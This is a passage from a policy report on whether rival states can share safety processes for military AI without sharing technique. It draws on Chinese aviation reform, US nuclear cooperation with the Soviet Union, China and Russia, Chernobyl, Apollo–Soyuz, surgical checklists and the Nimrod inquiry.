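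Flight-data monitoring, a common tool of safety assurance, combines all three kinds of knowledge. Software reads the recordings from routine flights and flags any that went outside set limits, such as a descent that was too steep near the ground. The duty to do this is process, the choice of limits is technique, and the recordings are operational data. The analysis can be difficult. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* describes how analysts found out why a terrain warning system sounded in aircraft that were in no danger. Two changes based on their work reduced the false alarms. A navy that copied only the duty would collect many recordings without knowing which ones showed a problem.

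Annex 19 cannot explain China's improvement, because it took effect six years after Boeing reported the tenfold gain. Chinese airlines cut their accident rate with older and cruder tools, mainly rules, inspections, training and a regulator that could ground them.

### How much the rules themselves achieved

No published study appears to separate the effect of China's new rules from the effects of the other changes that came with them. Comparing countries by their audit results would not isolate the effect of the rules either, because a country that can pay for good inspectors can usually also buy new aircraft. A convincing study would need to compare airlines that flew similar aircraft with similarly trained crews but came under the new rules at different times.

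American airlines can serve as a crude control group. Their fatal accident rate more than halved, from one in nearly 2 million departures in 1997 to one in about 4.5 million in 2007. In a review article, Oster, Strong and Zorn report that IATA's worldwide accident rate improved by 42% in about a decade after 2000. They attribute the progress of airline safety to many sources, including better aircraft and avionics. If these advances helped Chinese airlines as much as American ones, they account for a little over a factor of two in the tenfold improvement in Boeing's figures. That leaves a factor of about four for changes particular to China.

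This estimate is loose. Boeing counted all accidents, while the American figure covers only fatal ones, and Chinese airlines had much more room to improve. They were also replacing Soviet-designed aircraft with Western ones, so technology probably helped them more than it helped American airlines. But Western aircraft alone were not enough to prevent crashes, and Chinese airlines lost a Boeing in 2002 and a Bombardier in 2004.

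Boeing's free courses started in 1994 and work on the regulations followed, but Fuller notes that crash rates remained high in the late 1990s while the industry kept growing. The CAAC changed after two disasters in the spring of 2002. The first was the crash near Busan. A few weeks later, an airliner crashed off Dalian, killing 112 people, and investigators blamed arson by a passenger. China's leaders then put Yang Yuanyuan, a veteran airline pilot, in charge of the CAAC and told him to show that China could meet world standards.

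Yang could close airlines that broke the rules and dismiss regulators who failed to enforce them. His agency temporarily banned domestic flights after midnight, restricted the formation of new airlines, and closed routes and airports. According to Yasuda, Yang also delayed deliveries of new aircraft, and airlines that ignored the new standards risked losing their licences. None of these measures required foreign engineering. Voss (2007), then president of the Flight Safety Foundation, an American non-profit, credited China's success to an autonomous regulator with the authority and resources to act.

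This history partly supports the case for sharing processes. Chinese aviation in the 1990s seems to have lacked anyone with the power to say no, and that kind of authority is a matter of process. However, Yang also expanded the training exchanges and admitted foreign investigators to crash sites, and several years of earlier training may have begun to take effect in the same period. He also slowed the industry's growth, which reduces accidents under any set of rules. It is unclear from the dates alone whether his authority would have worked with untrained inspectors and crews.

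### Ding's explanation for China's safety record

China often leads the world on measures of safety in civil aviation and nuclear power, and the FAA held it up as a model when advising India. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies why China did so well. In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that funds the project, he said that scholars usually credit the safe management of dangerous technology to democratic institutions, a free press and an active civil society. They point to the Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union and the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, then a poor country with a fast-growing industry. By this reasoning, China should have a bad record, since it is both authoritarian and still developing.

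Ding's early hypothesis emphasises international industry associations. One airline's crash damages every airline's reputation, so the stronger companies have good reason to help the weaker ones. The same applies to nuclear plants, whose operators formed a world association after Chernobyl. These associations share safety data privately. The manager of a badly run plant may let other operators compare its performance with theirs, but not if the public will see the result. Ding concludes that private shaming seems to work better than public shaming in the industries he has studied. He describes these findings as initial, and the secrecy of the associations makes their work hard to study.

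The other part of Ding's explanation is that China found its own way to get mistakes reported. Fear of punishment had kept Chinese aviation staff from reporting them. The FAA had protected people who report, but according to Ding's first interviews, China instead increased the punishment for failing to report and arrived at an equally rigorous reporting standard.

Yasuda's interviews suggest gaps in the Chinese solution. Boeing's chief adviser in China told him in 2013 that no pilot there would talk about a problem during taxiing, take-off or landing, for fear of being fired. Yasuda also describes air traffic controllers who refused to use airspace that regulators had temporarily opened, because they might lose their jobs over any complication.

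The two accounts may describe different kinds of information. The aircraft's recorder registers a heavy landing, so a pilot who conceals one risks exposure and punishment. No machine records a pilot's confusion about a taxiway sign, so the pilot can keep quiet about it without being caught. Punishing pilots for failing to report therefore works best where somebody can discover the event by other means.

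This matters for a military that is unwilling to promise sailors immunity. If a warship automatically records every contact labeled hostile and every veto, its navy can compare the recordings with the crew's reports and punish omissions. The navy would learn that an officer vetoed a launch against an airliner two seconds before firing, but it would be less likely to learn that the officer nearly allowed the launch because the previous 50 labels had been correct, which is what the designers most need to know.

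### Chinese military flying

People outside China cannot easily tell whether these gains reached the Chinese air force. The armed forces do not publish accident rates, and no known independent estimate compares their flying safety before and after the civil reforms.

The indirect evidence suggests a barrier between the CAAC and the military. Yasuda traces the CAAC's independence to a 1980 intervention by Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, that helped it distance itself from the military. That distance probably helped the regulator, but it also meant that the military did not come under its rules. However, military activity still affects civil flights. Yasuda reports that the military controls at least 70% of Chinese airspace and that its unannounced drills often delay flights. In 2014, military exercises forced a dozen airports in eastern China to cut their flights by a quarter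 for two months.

The FAA's head raised the division of airspace between military and civil users during a visit to Beijing in 1994. In 2010 the chairman of China Eastern Airlines asked for a review of how military and civil users manage the airspace, and Yasuda found that the arrangement had still not changed. Foreign advice and commercial pressure achieved much less where the armed forces made the decision. This is little evidence of how safely Chinese military pilots fly, but it is a bad sign for a programme aimed only at the armed forces.

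### Why airlines are an easier case than military AI

China's airlines and aviation officials had a good deal to lose from poor safety, because crashes embarrassed the government and the FAA could restrict flights to the United States. Boeing could also lose sales, so it had a reason to pay for training. A navy doesn't depend on passengers or on landing rights that a rival could withdraw. The nearest equivalent is the danger that a faulty weapon starts a crisis. That danger is serious, but commanders may see no evidence of it for years, whereas an airline can see when it loses passengers.

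China could also open its civil aviation to foreign inspectors with little risk to its security. Yang let American investigators visit the site of the 2004 crash within hours. Few navies would give a rival the same access to a warship whose classifier had failed, because the rival would see the ship's sensors and the weak points in its software.

Airlines also gain from knowing about one another's accidents. Many of them fly the same aircraft, so a fault in one country's fleet is a warning to the others, and the manufacturer has to tell everyone about the repair. Annex 13 provides a procedure for acting on this common interest. Rival navies build different weapons, train them on different data and may benefit if the other side's weapon fails in war. They would be most like two airlines if both had built on the same published AI model, because a flaw in that model could affect both. Ding's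 account of associations suggests that confidential exchange might suit navies better than publication, but the airlines and power plants he describes suffer when a competitor has an accident, and a navy may not.

Finally, the CAAC could put safety first because China was willing to accept delays. Asterisk's *China's Policy Failures*, an interview about Chinese regulation, argues that a good safety record is easier to achieve than a balance between safety, capacity and efficiency. An airline executive told Yasuda that Chinese controllers keep aircraft about three minutes apart where 90 seconds would do. Passengers wait longer as a result, and China has some of the world's worst delays. A navy can similarly reduce accidents without foreign techniques by forbidding automatic fire near air routes or keeping an unproven classifier ashore. But its commanders would have to accept slower reactions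 to real missiles, and they would want to know whether their rival had accepted the same.

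## What nuclear and space exchanges between rivals required

Chinese airlines received American safety rules together with aircraft, repair manuals and instructors. A government that wants to make a rival's nuclear weapons safer cannot share as much, because some of the help would improve the weapons or reveal how its own weapons work. The United States has still helped some nuclear powers prevent accidental or unauthorised detonations, but has refused to help others. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) tries to explain why.

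### Simple and complex safety methods

Scholars usually explained such refusals by the political risk to the helper or the risk of spreading weapons knowledge. Ding argues that the safety method itself matters too. He compares seatbelts with automatic braking. An engineer can design a seatbelt after hearing that a strap across the lap and chest holds a driver in place during a crash. Hearing that a car can brake by itself is not enough, because the engineer still has to learn which sensor readings are real obstacles, how late the car can safely brake and how many false stops drivers will tolerate. Much of this is tacit knowledge, learned on the job.

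A complex method also has to fit the system it protects. To adapt automatic braking to another company's car, an engineer needs to know the car's weight and how well its brakes grip. The equivalent details of a nuclear weapon are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. The recipient's scientists have to describe their problem without revealing too much, and the helper's scientists have to give useful advice without describing their own designs. Ding concludes that this requires trust built through sustained technical cooperation. Enemies can therefore share a simple method by describing the idea, but they can share a complex one only if their engineers already know each other.

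### Four American decisions

Ding tests the argument on four cases, using interviews and archives.

| Recipient | Safety methods | American decision | Contact between engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Basic | Shared | Very little |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Withheld | Growing, then cut off |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld | Little |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared | Extensive |

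The Soviet case centres on permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Early versions were fairly simple. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, spoke publicly about the locks at a symposium in Michigan. A Soviet engineer could learn from such a speech that the locks existed and that American commanders accepted them, then work out the rest independently. The United States shared the idea without needing to supply any locks. It is much harder to establish whether the idea influenced later Soviet locks. Ding asks why states share safety methods, not whether sharing them reduces the recipient's accidents.

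Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 as a private citizen and brought home a direct Chinese request for locks for nuclear weapons. Energy Department officials refused, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, told the department in 1994 that China seemed to rely on strict operating rules to keep its weapons safe, with few safety features built into them. His Chinese hosts wanted to discuss such features, but American officials limited the laboratories to subjects such as nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material.

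Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and American concern about its arsenal grew after the attacks of September 2001. Washington withheld weapon locks, partly because it feared that Pakistan would keep locked weapons at higher readiness. American newspapers reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials suspected any American device might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. Pakistan did accept equipment for guarding sites and detecting intruders, but its officials reportedly would not show the Americans where they used it. Pakistan also set up a programme, much like the American one, to screen the people who handle its weapons. It could do this without giving foreigners access to a weapon, because a screening programme specifies who must pass which checks, how often, and who can remove someone from the job.

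Cooperation with Russia went furthest. Directors of American and Russian weapons laboratories began visiting each other in 1992, and in December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange unclassified technical information on the safety and security of warheads. Engineers held workshops and worked on a shared vocabulary. The Russian word *bezopasnost* means both "safety" and "security", so a Russian reader might mistake a rule about fires for one about guards. The Chinese word *anquan* has the same double meaning, and in 2008 American and Chinese scientists published an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms.

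The four cases fit Ding's argument, but they also fit the simpler explanation that Russia had much less to learn than China. Hecker describes the work with Russian scientists as a collaboration between peers. The Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, while China had conducted 45 or 46. American officials therefore had less to fear from a workshop with Russians, because any weapons knowledge that slipped out would have mattered less. Russia was also short of money in the 1990s, and Washington feared that Russian nuclear material might be stolen. Regular contact between engineers may have been necessary, but the comparison cannot show that the lack of it stopped the transfers to China and Pakistan.

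### What Chinese specialists learned in America

Protecting nuclear material shows in more detail what it took to pass on a complex process. A plant that handles plutonium needs a ledger of its stock, rules about who may move the plutonium, and somebody independent to check the figures. It also needs instruments that can measure the plutonium in a sealed container without opening it, and people who understand the instruments' errors. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a missing kilogram was stolen or mismeasured. The ledger and rules are process, the measurement is technique, and the quantities are operational data.

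American laboratories taught all of this to China's civilian nuclear institutes from 1984, through courses, lectures in China and long working visits. By July 1994, five Chinese scientists had completed such visits. According to Hecker, they laid the foundation of China's nuclear material accounting system, which they applied first at the country's two nuclear power plants. A programme between the two countries' weapons laboratories followed. After five major workshops in two years, the two sides spent a week in June 1998 demonstrating an integrated protection system to Chinese officials at a civilian institute in Beijing.

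China's civilian nuclear regulator learned in a similar way. Pan reports in *The Foreign Service Journal* that the United States began helping China build its capacity for regulating nuclear safety in 1981, almost from nothing. By the late 1980s, Chinese specialists were spending months or even years at the American regulator and laboratories. Many rose to senior posts at home and introduced American practices there. Few people took part, but they stayed long enough to learn the work and later had the authority to change how others did it.

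Some of what Chinese visitors learned about organisation had military value. Hecker believes China's weapons scientists cared more about how American laboratories worked than about weapons data, because data go out of date quickly. The main Chinese weapons laboratory has since rebuilt itself along American lines. It ties computer simulations closely to experiments and runs its own graduate school, partly so that know-how does not disappear when older scientists retire. Scientists returning from the West brought the habit of checking computer codes against experiments, which makes a weapons programme safer and more capable.

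This precedent casts some doubt on the idea that processes are the harmless part of safety work. A navy that learns how to organise independent tests of a classifier may well build better classifiers of every kind. But the effect of the laboratory visits is hard to isolate, because China could also learn from published research and from the many students it sent to American universities. Hecker is also defending a programme he led against the charge that China mostly stole its knowledge. A government panel found that espionage had probably sped up some Chinese weapons work.

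The Americans also gained information. Agnew took rock samples from the tunnels at the Chinese test site and gave them to Los Alamos for analysis. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 worked on foreign intelligence analysis. Pan reports that the United States later used what American visitors learned about the tunnels' depth and geology to estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. This makes Pakistan's refusal to show its sites look reasonable. An engineer who visits a rival's navy to help it test a classifier will see its test range, its radars and the kinds of target it practises against, even if these are not on the agenda.

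### The end of the laboratory programme

In 1999 a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing American warhead designs. An expert panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage, but thought it had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also urged the government to keep up scientific contacts, which might help with safety, command and control. The Chinese weapons laboratory nevertheless broke off its work with the American laboratories.

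Attempts to restart the programme failed over the wording of a letter. In the early 2000s General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research, asked for a letter that called the past cooperation legal and mutually beneficial. American officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Hecker learned that the dispute was partly personal. Many Chinese people had believed the accusations, and the scientists who built China's weapons felt that even friends and family now believed they had copied others' work. An exchange can fail even when governments agree on every technical detail, because one side appears to have learned or stolen from the other.

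Cooperation continued with Chinese civilian institutes. Hecker writes that he does not know how much of it reached China's military nuclear sites, but later writes that he believes security improved at all of them. The first statement is safer to rely on because the Americans had lost direct contact with the weapons laboratory.

A later programme came close to sharing processes alone. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes workshops that Stanford University held with Chinese nuclear experts between 2014 and 2020. To avoid transferring intellectual property, the organisers focused on how to define a threat, model it and weigh a security system's requirements against one another. They assumed that China could build any equipment it considered essential. Participants also worked through invented terrorist attacks in tabletop exercises.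 The programme created professional relationships and new ideas for joint work, but its record does not measure whether any site became safer.

Sometimes it took personal contact to convince a rival that a danger existed. When the Stanford contacts began to discuss nuclear terrorism in 2004, Hecker found that his Chinese colleagues considered it mainly a foreign problem. It took several visits and detailed discussion of American experience to change their minds. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved physical protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. A published list of threats would have reached Hecker's colleagues much sooner, but they might not have thought it applied to them.

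### US–China contacts in 2026

The most visible remnant of this cooperation is a nuclear security training centre on the outskirts of Beijing. The two presidents agreed in January 2011 to build it, and it opened in 2016. Thorpe, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, reports that it trains staff from across the Asia-Pacific to test security equipment, detect intruders, respond to attacks and stop smuggling. He doubts that the two governments could build such a centre today.

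The United States sharply restricted civil nuclear exports to China in 2018. China suspended official nuclear talks in 2024 after American arms sales to Taiwan, according to Kurdistan24's *U.S. Alleges China Conducted Secret Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Pact Expires*, citing the Washington Post. NTI (2026) says strategic competition has derailed official engagement between the two governments on nuclear security.

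Experts still meet at the centre, where NTI and two Chinese organisations, one of which runs it, held an unofficial dialogue on 28 and 29 July 2026. AI was one of its three themes. Thorpe reports that the participants agreed that humans must remain involved at every stage when nuclear facilities use AI, and that states with growing nuclear programmes should prioritise training in AI safety. They also discussed how AI might help test security against more realistic threats, and how machine errors and excessive trust in models might weaken security. These are general principles that do not depend on how a particular facility works. In the 1990s, by comparison, the two countries' scientists set up a working system together.

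Official interest revived in the autumn. Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites* (2026), citing CNN, describes informal talks about letting officials visit each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea the Chinese side raised first. In November NTI (2026) announced that former senior American officials had met Chinese counterparts in Beijing to discuss the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. After a summit in Shenzhen, the United States, Russia and China announced a joint dialogue on reducing nuclear risks on 19 November. The Egyptian news report *اتفاق ثلاثي بين أمريكا وروسيا والصين لخفض المخاطر النووية وزيادة إمدادات النفط* (Elbalad, 2026) notes that their statement gave no timetable for binding talks on cutting arsenals.

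### Reactor safety after Chernobyl

Much of what nuclear engineers exchanged after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 was procedure. The simplest part was a convention, adopted that September, that requires states to report the time, place and nature of any nuclear accident that could send radiation across a border. The five recognised nuclear powers also said they would report accidents involving nuclear weapons, which the convention does not require. One government can follow such a reporting rule without learning any engineering from another.

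Soviet experts gave the International Atomic Energy Agency a long and unusually open account of the Chernobyl accident in Vienna in August 1986, but they put most of the blame on the operators. By 1992, the agency's advisers had concluded that the reactor's design deserved much more of the blame. One fault was that the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly raise its power as they went in. Engineers had noticed this at another Soviet plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected it. Foreign readers of the 1986 account could have wrongly concluded that better discipline in the control room would largely have solved the problem.

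Plant operators set up their own exchange, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in Moscow in 1989. In a WANO peer review, experienced staff from other plants and countries typically spend two or three weeks at a plant. They watch shift handovers, follow maintenance crews, compare what they see with agreed standards and give the plant's managers a confidential report. These visits are more useful than sending a plant the written standards because the reviewers have run reactors themselves and can tell a careful shift handover from one where staff only fill in the form.

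Emergency procedures are the clearest example of how a process changes when it is shared. American operators once had separate instructions for each type of accident, so they had to identify the accident before they could choose the right ones. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water when the reactor needed more. American plants then adopted procedures based on symptoms, such as temperature and pressure, that tell the crew how to keep the core cool even if they do not know the cause.

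After Chernobyl, American specialists helped operators of Soviet-designed reactors to do the same. The approach was easy to explain, but the instructions could not simply be translated. Some Soviet reactors hold their fuel in one large pressure vessel, as most American ones do, while the Chernobyl type has more than 1,600 pressure tubes running through blocks of graphite. The temperature at which a crew must act, the pumps available and the time before the fuel overheats all differ. With help from foreign advisers who had done the same at home, local engineers had to work these out for each design, write new instructions and train crews to use them.

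A navy would face the same task with a rule that the crew must switch off automatic firing when the classifier behaves strangely. It would have to define "strangely", and the definition would depend on the classifier, the ship's other sensors and how many seconds the officers have to act.

### Apollo–Soyuz

An American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit on 17 July 1975, and their crews visited each other. The governments had agreed on the flight in May 1972, while both were building missiles aimed at each other. Because an accident in either craft could kill both crews, each side had to satisfy itself that the other's spacecraft was safe.

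Cabin air was one of the main hazards. Apollo carried almost pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure, while Soyuz carried ordinary air at sea-level pressure. A cosmonaut who moved straight into Apollo could have suffered decompression sickness, and clothing that is safe in air may burn fiercely in oxygen. The Americans built an airlock module to connect the two craft. The Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz to about two-thirds of normal for the joint part of the flight and made the cosmonauts' clothing from a more fire-resistant material. Neither side could have found these solutions without knowing the other's cabin pressure, gas mixture and materials.

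Joint working groups recorded such facts in agreed documents. The documents specified the dimensions on which the docking mechanisms had to match, and each side built its own. Each side also gave the other safety assessments of its spacecraft, covering hazards such as fire and loss of cabin pressure. This exchange may be the closest precedent for two rivals sharing safety cases.

NASA could not learn everything it needed from documents. Three cosmonauts had died in June 1971 when a valve opened and their Soyuz lost its air, and NASA wanted to know the cause and the fix. Another Soyuz failed to dock with a space station in August 1974. In April 1975, three months before the joint flight, a Soviet rocket failed during launch and its crew had to make an emergency landing. The Soviets explained that the rocket was an older version of the one they would use in July. Senator William Proxmire still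 wanted to postpone the flight, but NASA went ahead. By then its engineers had worked with their Soviet counterparts for about three years, and the crews had trained in both countries and learned each other's language.

Each side needed to explain only the hazards that could affect the joint flight. The exchange also had a purpose that military AI usually lacks, since rival navies don't put their sailors aboard each other's ships. The nearest equivalent is an encounter at sea between two navies' autonomous boats. Each navy needs to know how the other's boat will react to a close approach, and the two could exchange assessments of that behaviour alone.

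### What can travel on paper

Written material was enough for some of these exchanges, but others had to go beyond it. The table applies these examples to the warship and its classifier.

| What one state passes on | Precedent | Is paper enough? | Equivalent for the warship |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of a simple safeguard | Public speech about nuclear locks | Yes, if the receiver can build it | A missing sensor reading must never count as agreement |
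| Reporting rules | 1986 accident convention | Yes | Whom to notify after a false launch, and what to say |
| Rules on authority | Screening of people who handle weapons | Yes, but outsiders cannot check that anyone obeys | A named officer may keep the classifier ashore |
| Shared terms | English–Chinese glossary | To use, yes; experts from both sides must write it | What counts as a near miss or a veto |
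| Emergency instructions | Procedures for Soviet-designed reactors | Only the general approach | When the crew must leave automatic mode |
| Assessments of one's own system | Apollo–Soyuz | Only with meetings to question them | How an autonomous boat reacts to a close approach |
| Judgement of whether safety work is good | Peer reviews and long stays at laboratories | No | Whether 4,000 replayed departures are enough |

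Almost everything in the table is a process, but only some of these processes can be shared in writing alone. A written rule is enough if it is the same for every system. People are needed when the receiver has to adapt the rule to its own equipment or judge whether the work was done well. The items that need people also expose the most, because a visitor has to see a test to judge it.

Contacts between rival states' experts take years to build. RAND concludes from the history of nuclear locks that earlier engagement between experts can be critical to later cooperation. The first Chinese delegation visited Los Alamos in 1978, but the weapons laboratories did not get approval to work together until sixteen years later. Governments that wait until after an AI accident to look for the right engineers will probably be limited to sharing a glossary and a reporting form.

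## Whether processes prevent accidents without the technique behind them

A glossary and a reporting form are worth sending only if organisations that adopt such tools then have fewer accidents. Researchers have tested this outside the armed forces, mainly in companies that set up safety management systems and hospitals that introduced surgical checklists. Their results range from large improvements to none.

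### Safety management systems

Australia has required its scheduled airlines to have a safety management system since 2009. Its accident investigator, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, later published *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas 2012), which searched seven databases for studies that measured an effect on safety. Of 2,009 articles, 37 qualified. Only 14 of those dealt with rare, catastrophic accidents such as a refinery explosion or an airliner crash, and the rest studied ordinary workplace injuries. Three came from aviation and none from railways.

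Thomas graded the studies on a scale that Australia's health research council uses for medical evidence.

| Type of study | Number |
|---|---|
| Review of randomised trials | 1 |
| Randomised trial | 1 |
| Comparison of organisations over the same period | 17 |
| Comparison without a parallel control group | 2 |
| Outcomes measured only afterwards | 16 |

The evidence in the top two rows is weaker than it looks. The earlier review found only one randomised trial among its 13 papers, and the randomised trial in the second row did not measure whether safety improved. Many of the other studies asked managers to rate both their safety system and their safety record. An optimistic manager will rate both highly, which makes the ratings correlate even if the system does nothing.

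Two studies, in manufacturing and chemicals, found significantly lower accident rates at companies with certified systems, but those companies may have been better run to begin with. Studies also differ on which parts of a system reduce injuries. A construction study pointed to incident investigation, audits, the management of subcontractors and safety incentives, while a study of American manufacturers pointed to identifying hazards, tracking the measures taken against them and promoting health.

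Thomas found only four studies of rare catastrophes that used objective data. A European study found that scores from a standard audit did not predict injuries or leaks of dangerous materials. An American study found no real relationship between a company's everyday safety record and its catastrophic accidents, so a year with few minor faults would not assure a navy that a catastrophe was unlikely. A British study of offshore oil and gas did link committed management to fewer accidents.

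Thomas suspects that the results are poor partly because rare events are hard to count. Suppose researchers follow 100 plants for five years, each plant normally has one disaster every 50 years, and a safety management system halves the risk at 50 of them. They should expect about five disasters at the plants without the system and two or three at the others, a difference that chance could easily produce.

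Thomas still concludes that safety management systems appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, although he writes that even the latest research cannot adequately answer the question. He repeats the old remark that nobody ever ran a randomised trial of the parachute, since what we already know is enough to justify some measures. The comparison suits an interlock that physically blocks a launch better than a hazard log, which prevents accidents only if somebody reads an entry and acts on it.

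Later evidence is thin, but it also points to how people use these systems. The ATSB's *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* is examining common deficiencies in airlines' systems because several recent investigations found significant problems with them. In testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, an expert told Canadian legislators that a safety management system needs the support of a mature safety culture.

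### Surgical checklists

Hospitals are easier to study because surgeons perform thousands of operations and complications are common enough to count. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a one-page checklist for operating teams, who stop before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm such things as the patient's identity, the planned operation and the number of instruments. The checklist is nearly all process and does not teach surgical technique, which the people who use it already have.

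*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted the checklist. The share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and deaths also fell, even though teams did not complete every item. Patient Safety Solutions' newsletter *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* describes a past debate over whether the checklist or the change of culture around it made the difference.

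Ontario then tried the checklist on a much larger scale when a provincial policy pushed every hospital to adopt it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, which performed more than 109,000 operations in the first period.

| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
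|---|---|---|
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% |
| Relative fall | 36% | 1% |

The death rate in Ontario fell from 0.71% to 0.65%. Neither this change nor the change in complications was statistically significant, but the estimate for complications is more precise relative to the original rate. If the hospitals performed about as many operations after adoption as before, the margin of error on the change in complications is roughly 0.16 percentage points. The true fall is then unlikely to exceed 0.2 points, or about 5% of the original rate, so the study practically rules out a gain like the one in 2009. The margin on deaths is about 0.07 points, so the death rate could have fallen by nearly a fifth.

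One explanation is that Ontario's teams filled in the form without carrying out the steps on it. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* summarises an editorial in which Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted the nearly perfect compliance that hospitals reported. Another is that the teams had less to gain because their complication rate was already much lower, though Urbach and colleagues took that rate from administrative records, which may miss some complications. The 2009 study also had no parallel group of hospitals without the checklist, so something else may have caused part of the improvement it found.

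Later research has not settled the matter. *Safety of surgery*, an appraisal of meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of others), found that they link checklists to fewer complications and deaths, but rated confidence in them as critically low. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies and found mixed results. In one of them, on 6,935 American patients, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but overall infections barely changed and deaths did not fall. That hospital had also trained and coached its teams. More encouragingly, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) cites a national programme in Scotland that researchers linked to a 36.6% relative fall in mortality.

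A navy that received a foreign checklist and ordered its whole fleet to use it would be more like an Ontario hospital than one that volunteered for a trial. It would also lack the expertise that every hospital had. Surgeons who stop to confirm that antibiotics were given know what to do if they weren't, but officers who stop to confirm that a classifier suits local air traffic may have no idea how to find out.

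### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had escaped into a bay in the lower fuselage and ignited on a duct that carried hot air from the engines. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, traced the danger to the duct's design in about 1969 and to modifications in about 1979 and 1989.

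Britain had a process for finding such flaws. From September 2002 its Ministry of Defence required a safety case for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturer, analysed the Nimrod's hazards. A ministry project team managed the work and completed the last phase, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The process included a list of hazards and an official's signature.

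The Review's executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the fatal hazard passed the safety checks. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire caused by the hot duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company implied that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports, and the Ministry of Defence's team did not read them carefully. The team later assessed the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

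Several statements in the safety case were also false, and the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists the main ones. The manual is guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that Britain set up after the Review.

| Statement in the safety case | Actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| Fire detection and suppression protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | It was in use throughout the flight, to supply an air conditioning system |
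| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 the operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

Anyone who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected most of these errors without special analysis. Even the leak rate needed only arithmetic to check. If one in a million applied to the whole aircraft, the fleet would have had to fly about 26 million hours a year to leak that often. But Haddon-Cave (2017) said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, that nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, helped write the safety case. Very few people there knew it existed. The people who wrote it handed it over for signature at a PowerPoint session.

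The Nimrod Review named ten people for significant criticism: three at BAE Systems, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ and two former heads of defence logistics. It also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for 30 years, which turned the safety work into a box-ticking exercise. Years of cuts and reorganisation lay behind this. The Review describes a goal of cutting the logistics organisation's output costs by 20% in five years, and a shift towards financial targets at the expense of airworthiness.

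Withheld engineering knowledge explains little of this failure. Somebody had already listed the hazard, H73, and the companies involved could have assessed it. They lacked a person who would refuse to sign while it was open. Three simple rules might have helped, and a rival could copy them without learning anything about British aircraft. The first would bar anyone from accepting a safety case while a catastrophic hazard is open or unclassified. The second would require reviewers to list the documents they have read, and the third would require people who operate the system to check every factual statement about it.

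The project team already had a safety management plan and did not follow it, so it might have ignored three more rules too. The fuel in the accident most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, which ran back along the fuselage and seeped into the bay. RAF crews had seen fuel do this before, but the safety case did not identify it as a hazard.

### When paperwork gives false confidence

A bad safety case can be worse than none, because people who trust it stop looking for hazards. The Military Aviation Authority points out that the false claim of fire suppression could discourage people from thinking harder about fire. Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety" and describes thick, glossy documents by consultants that made readers complacent.

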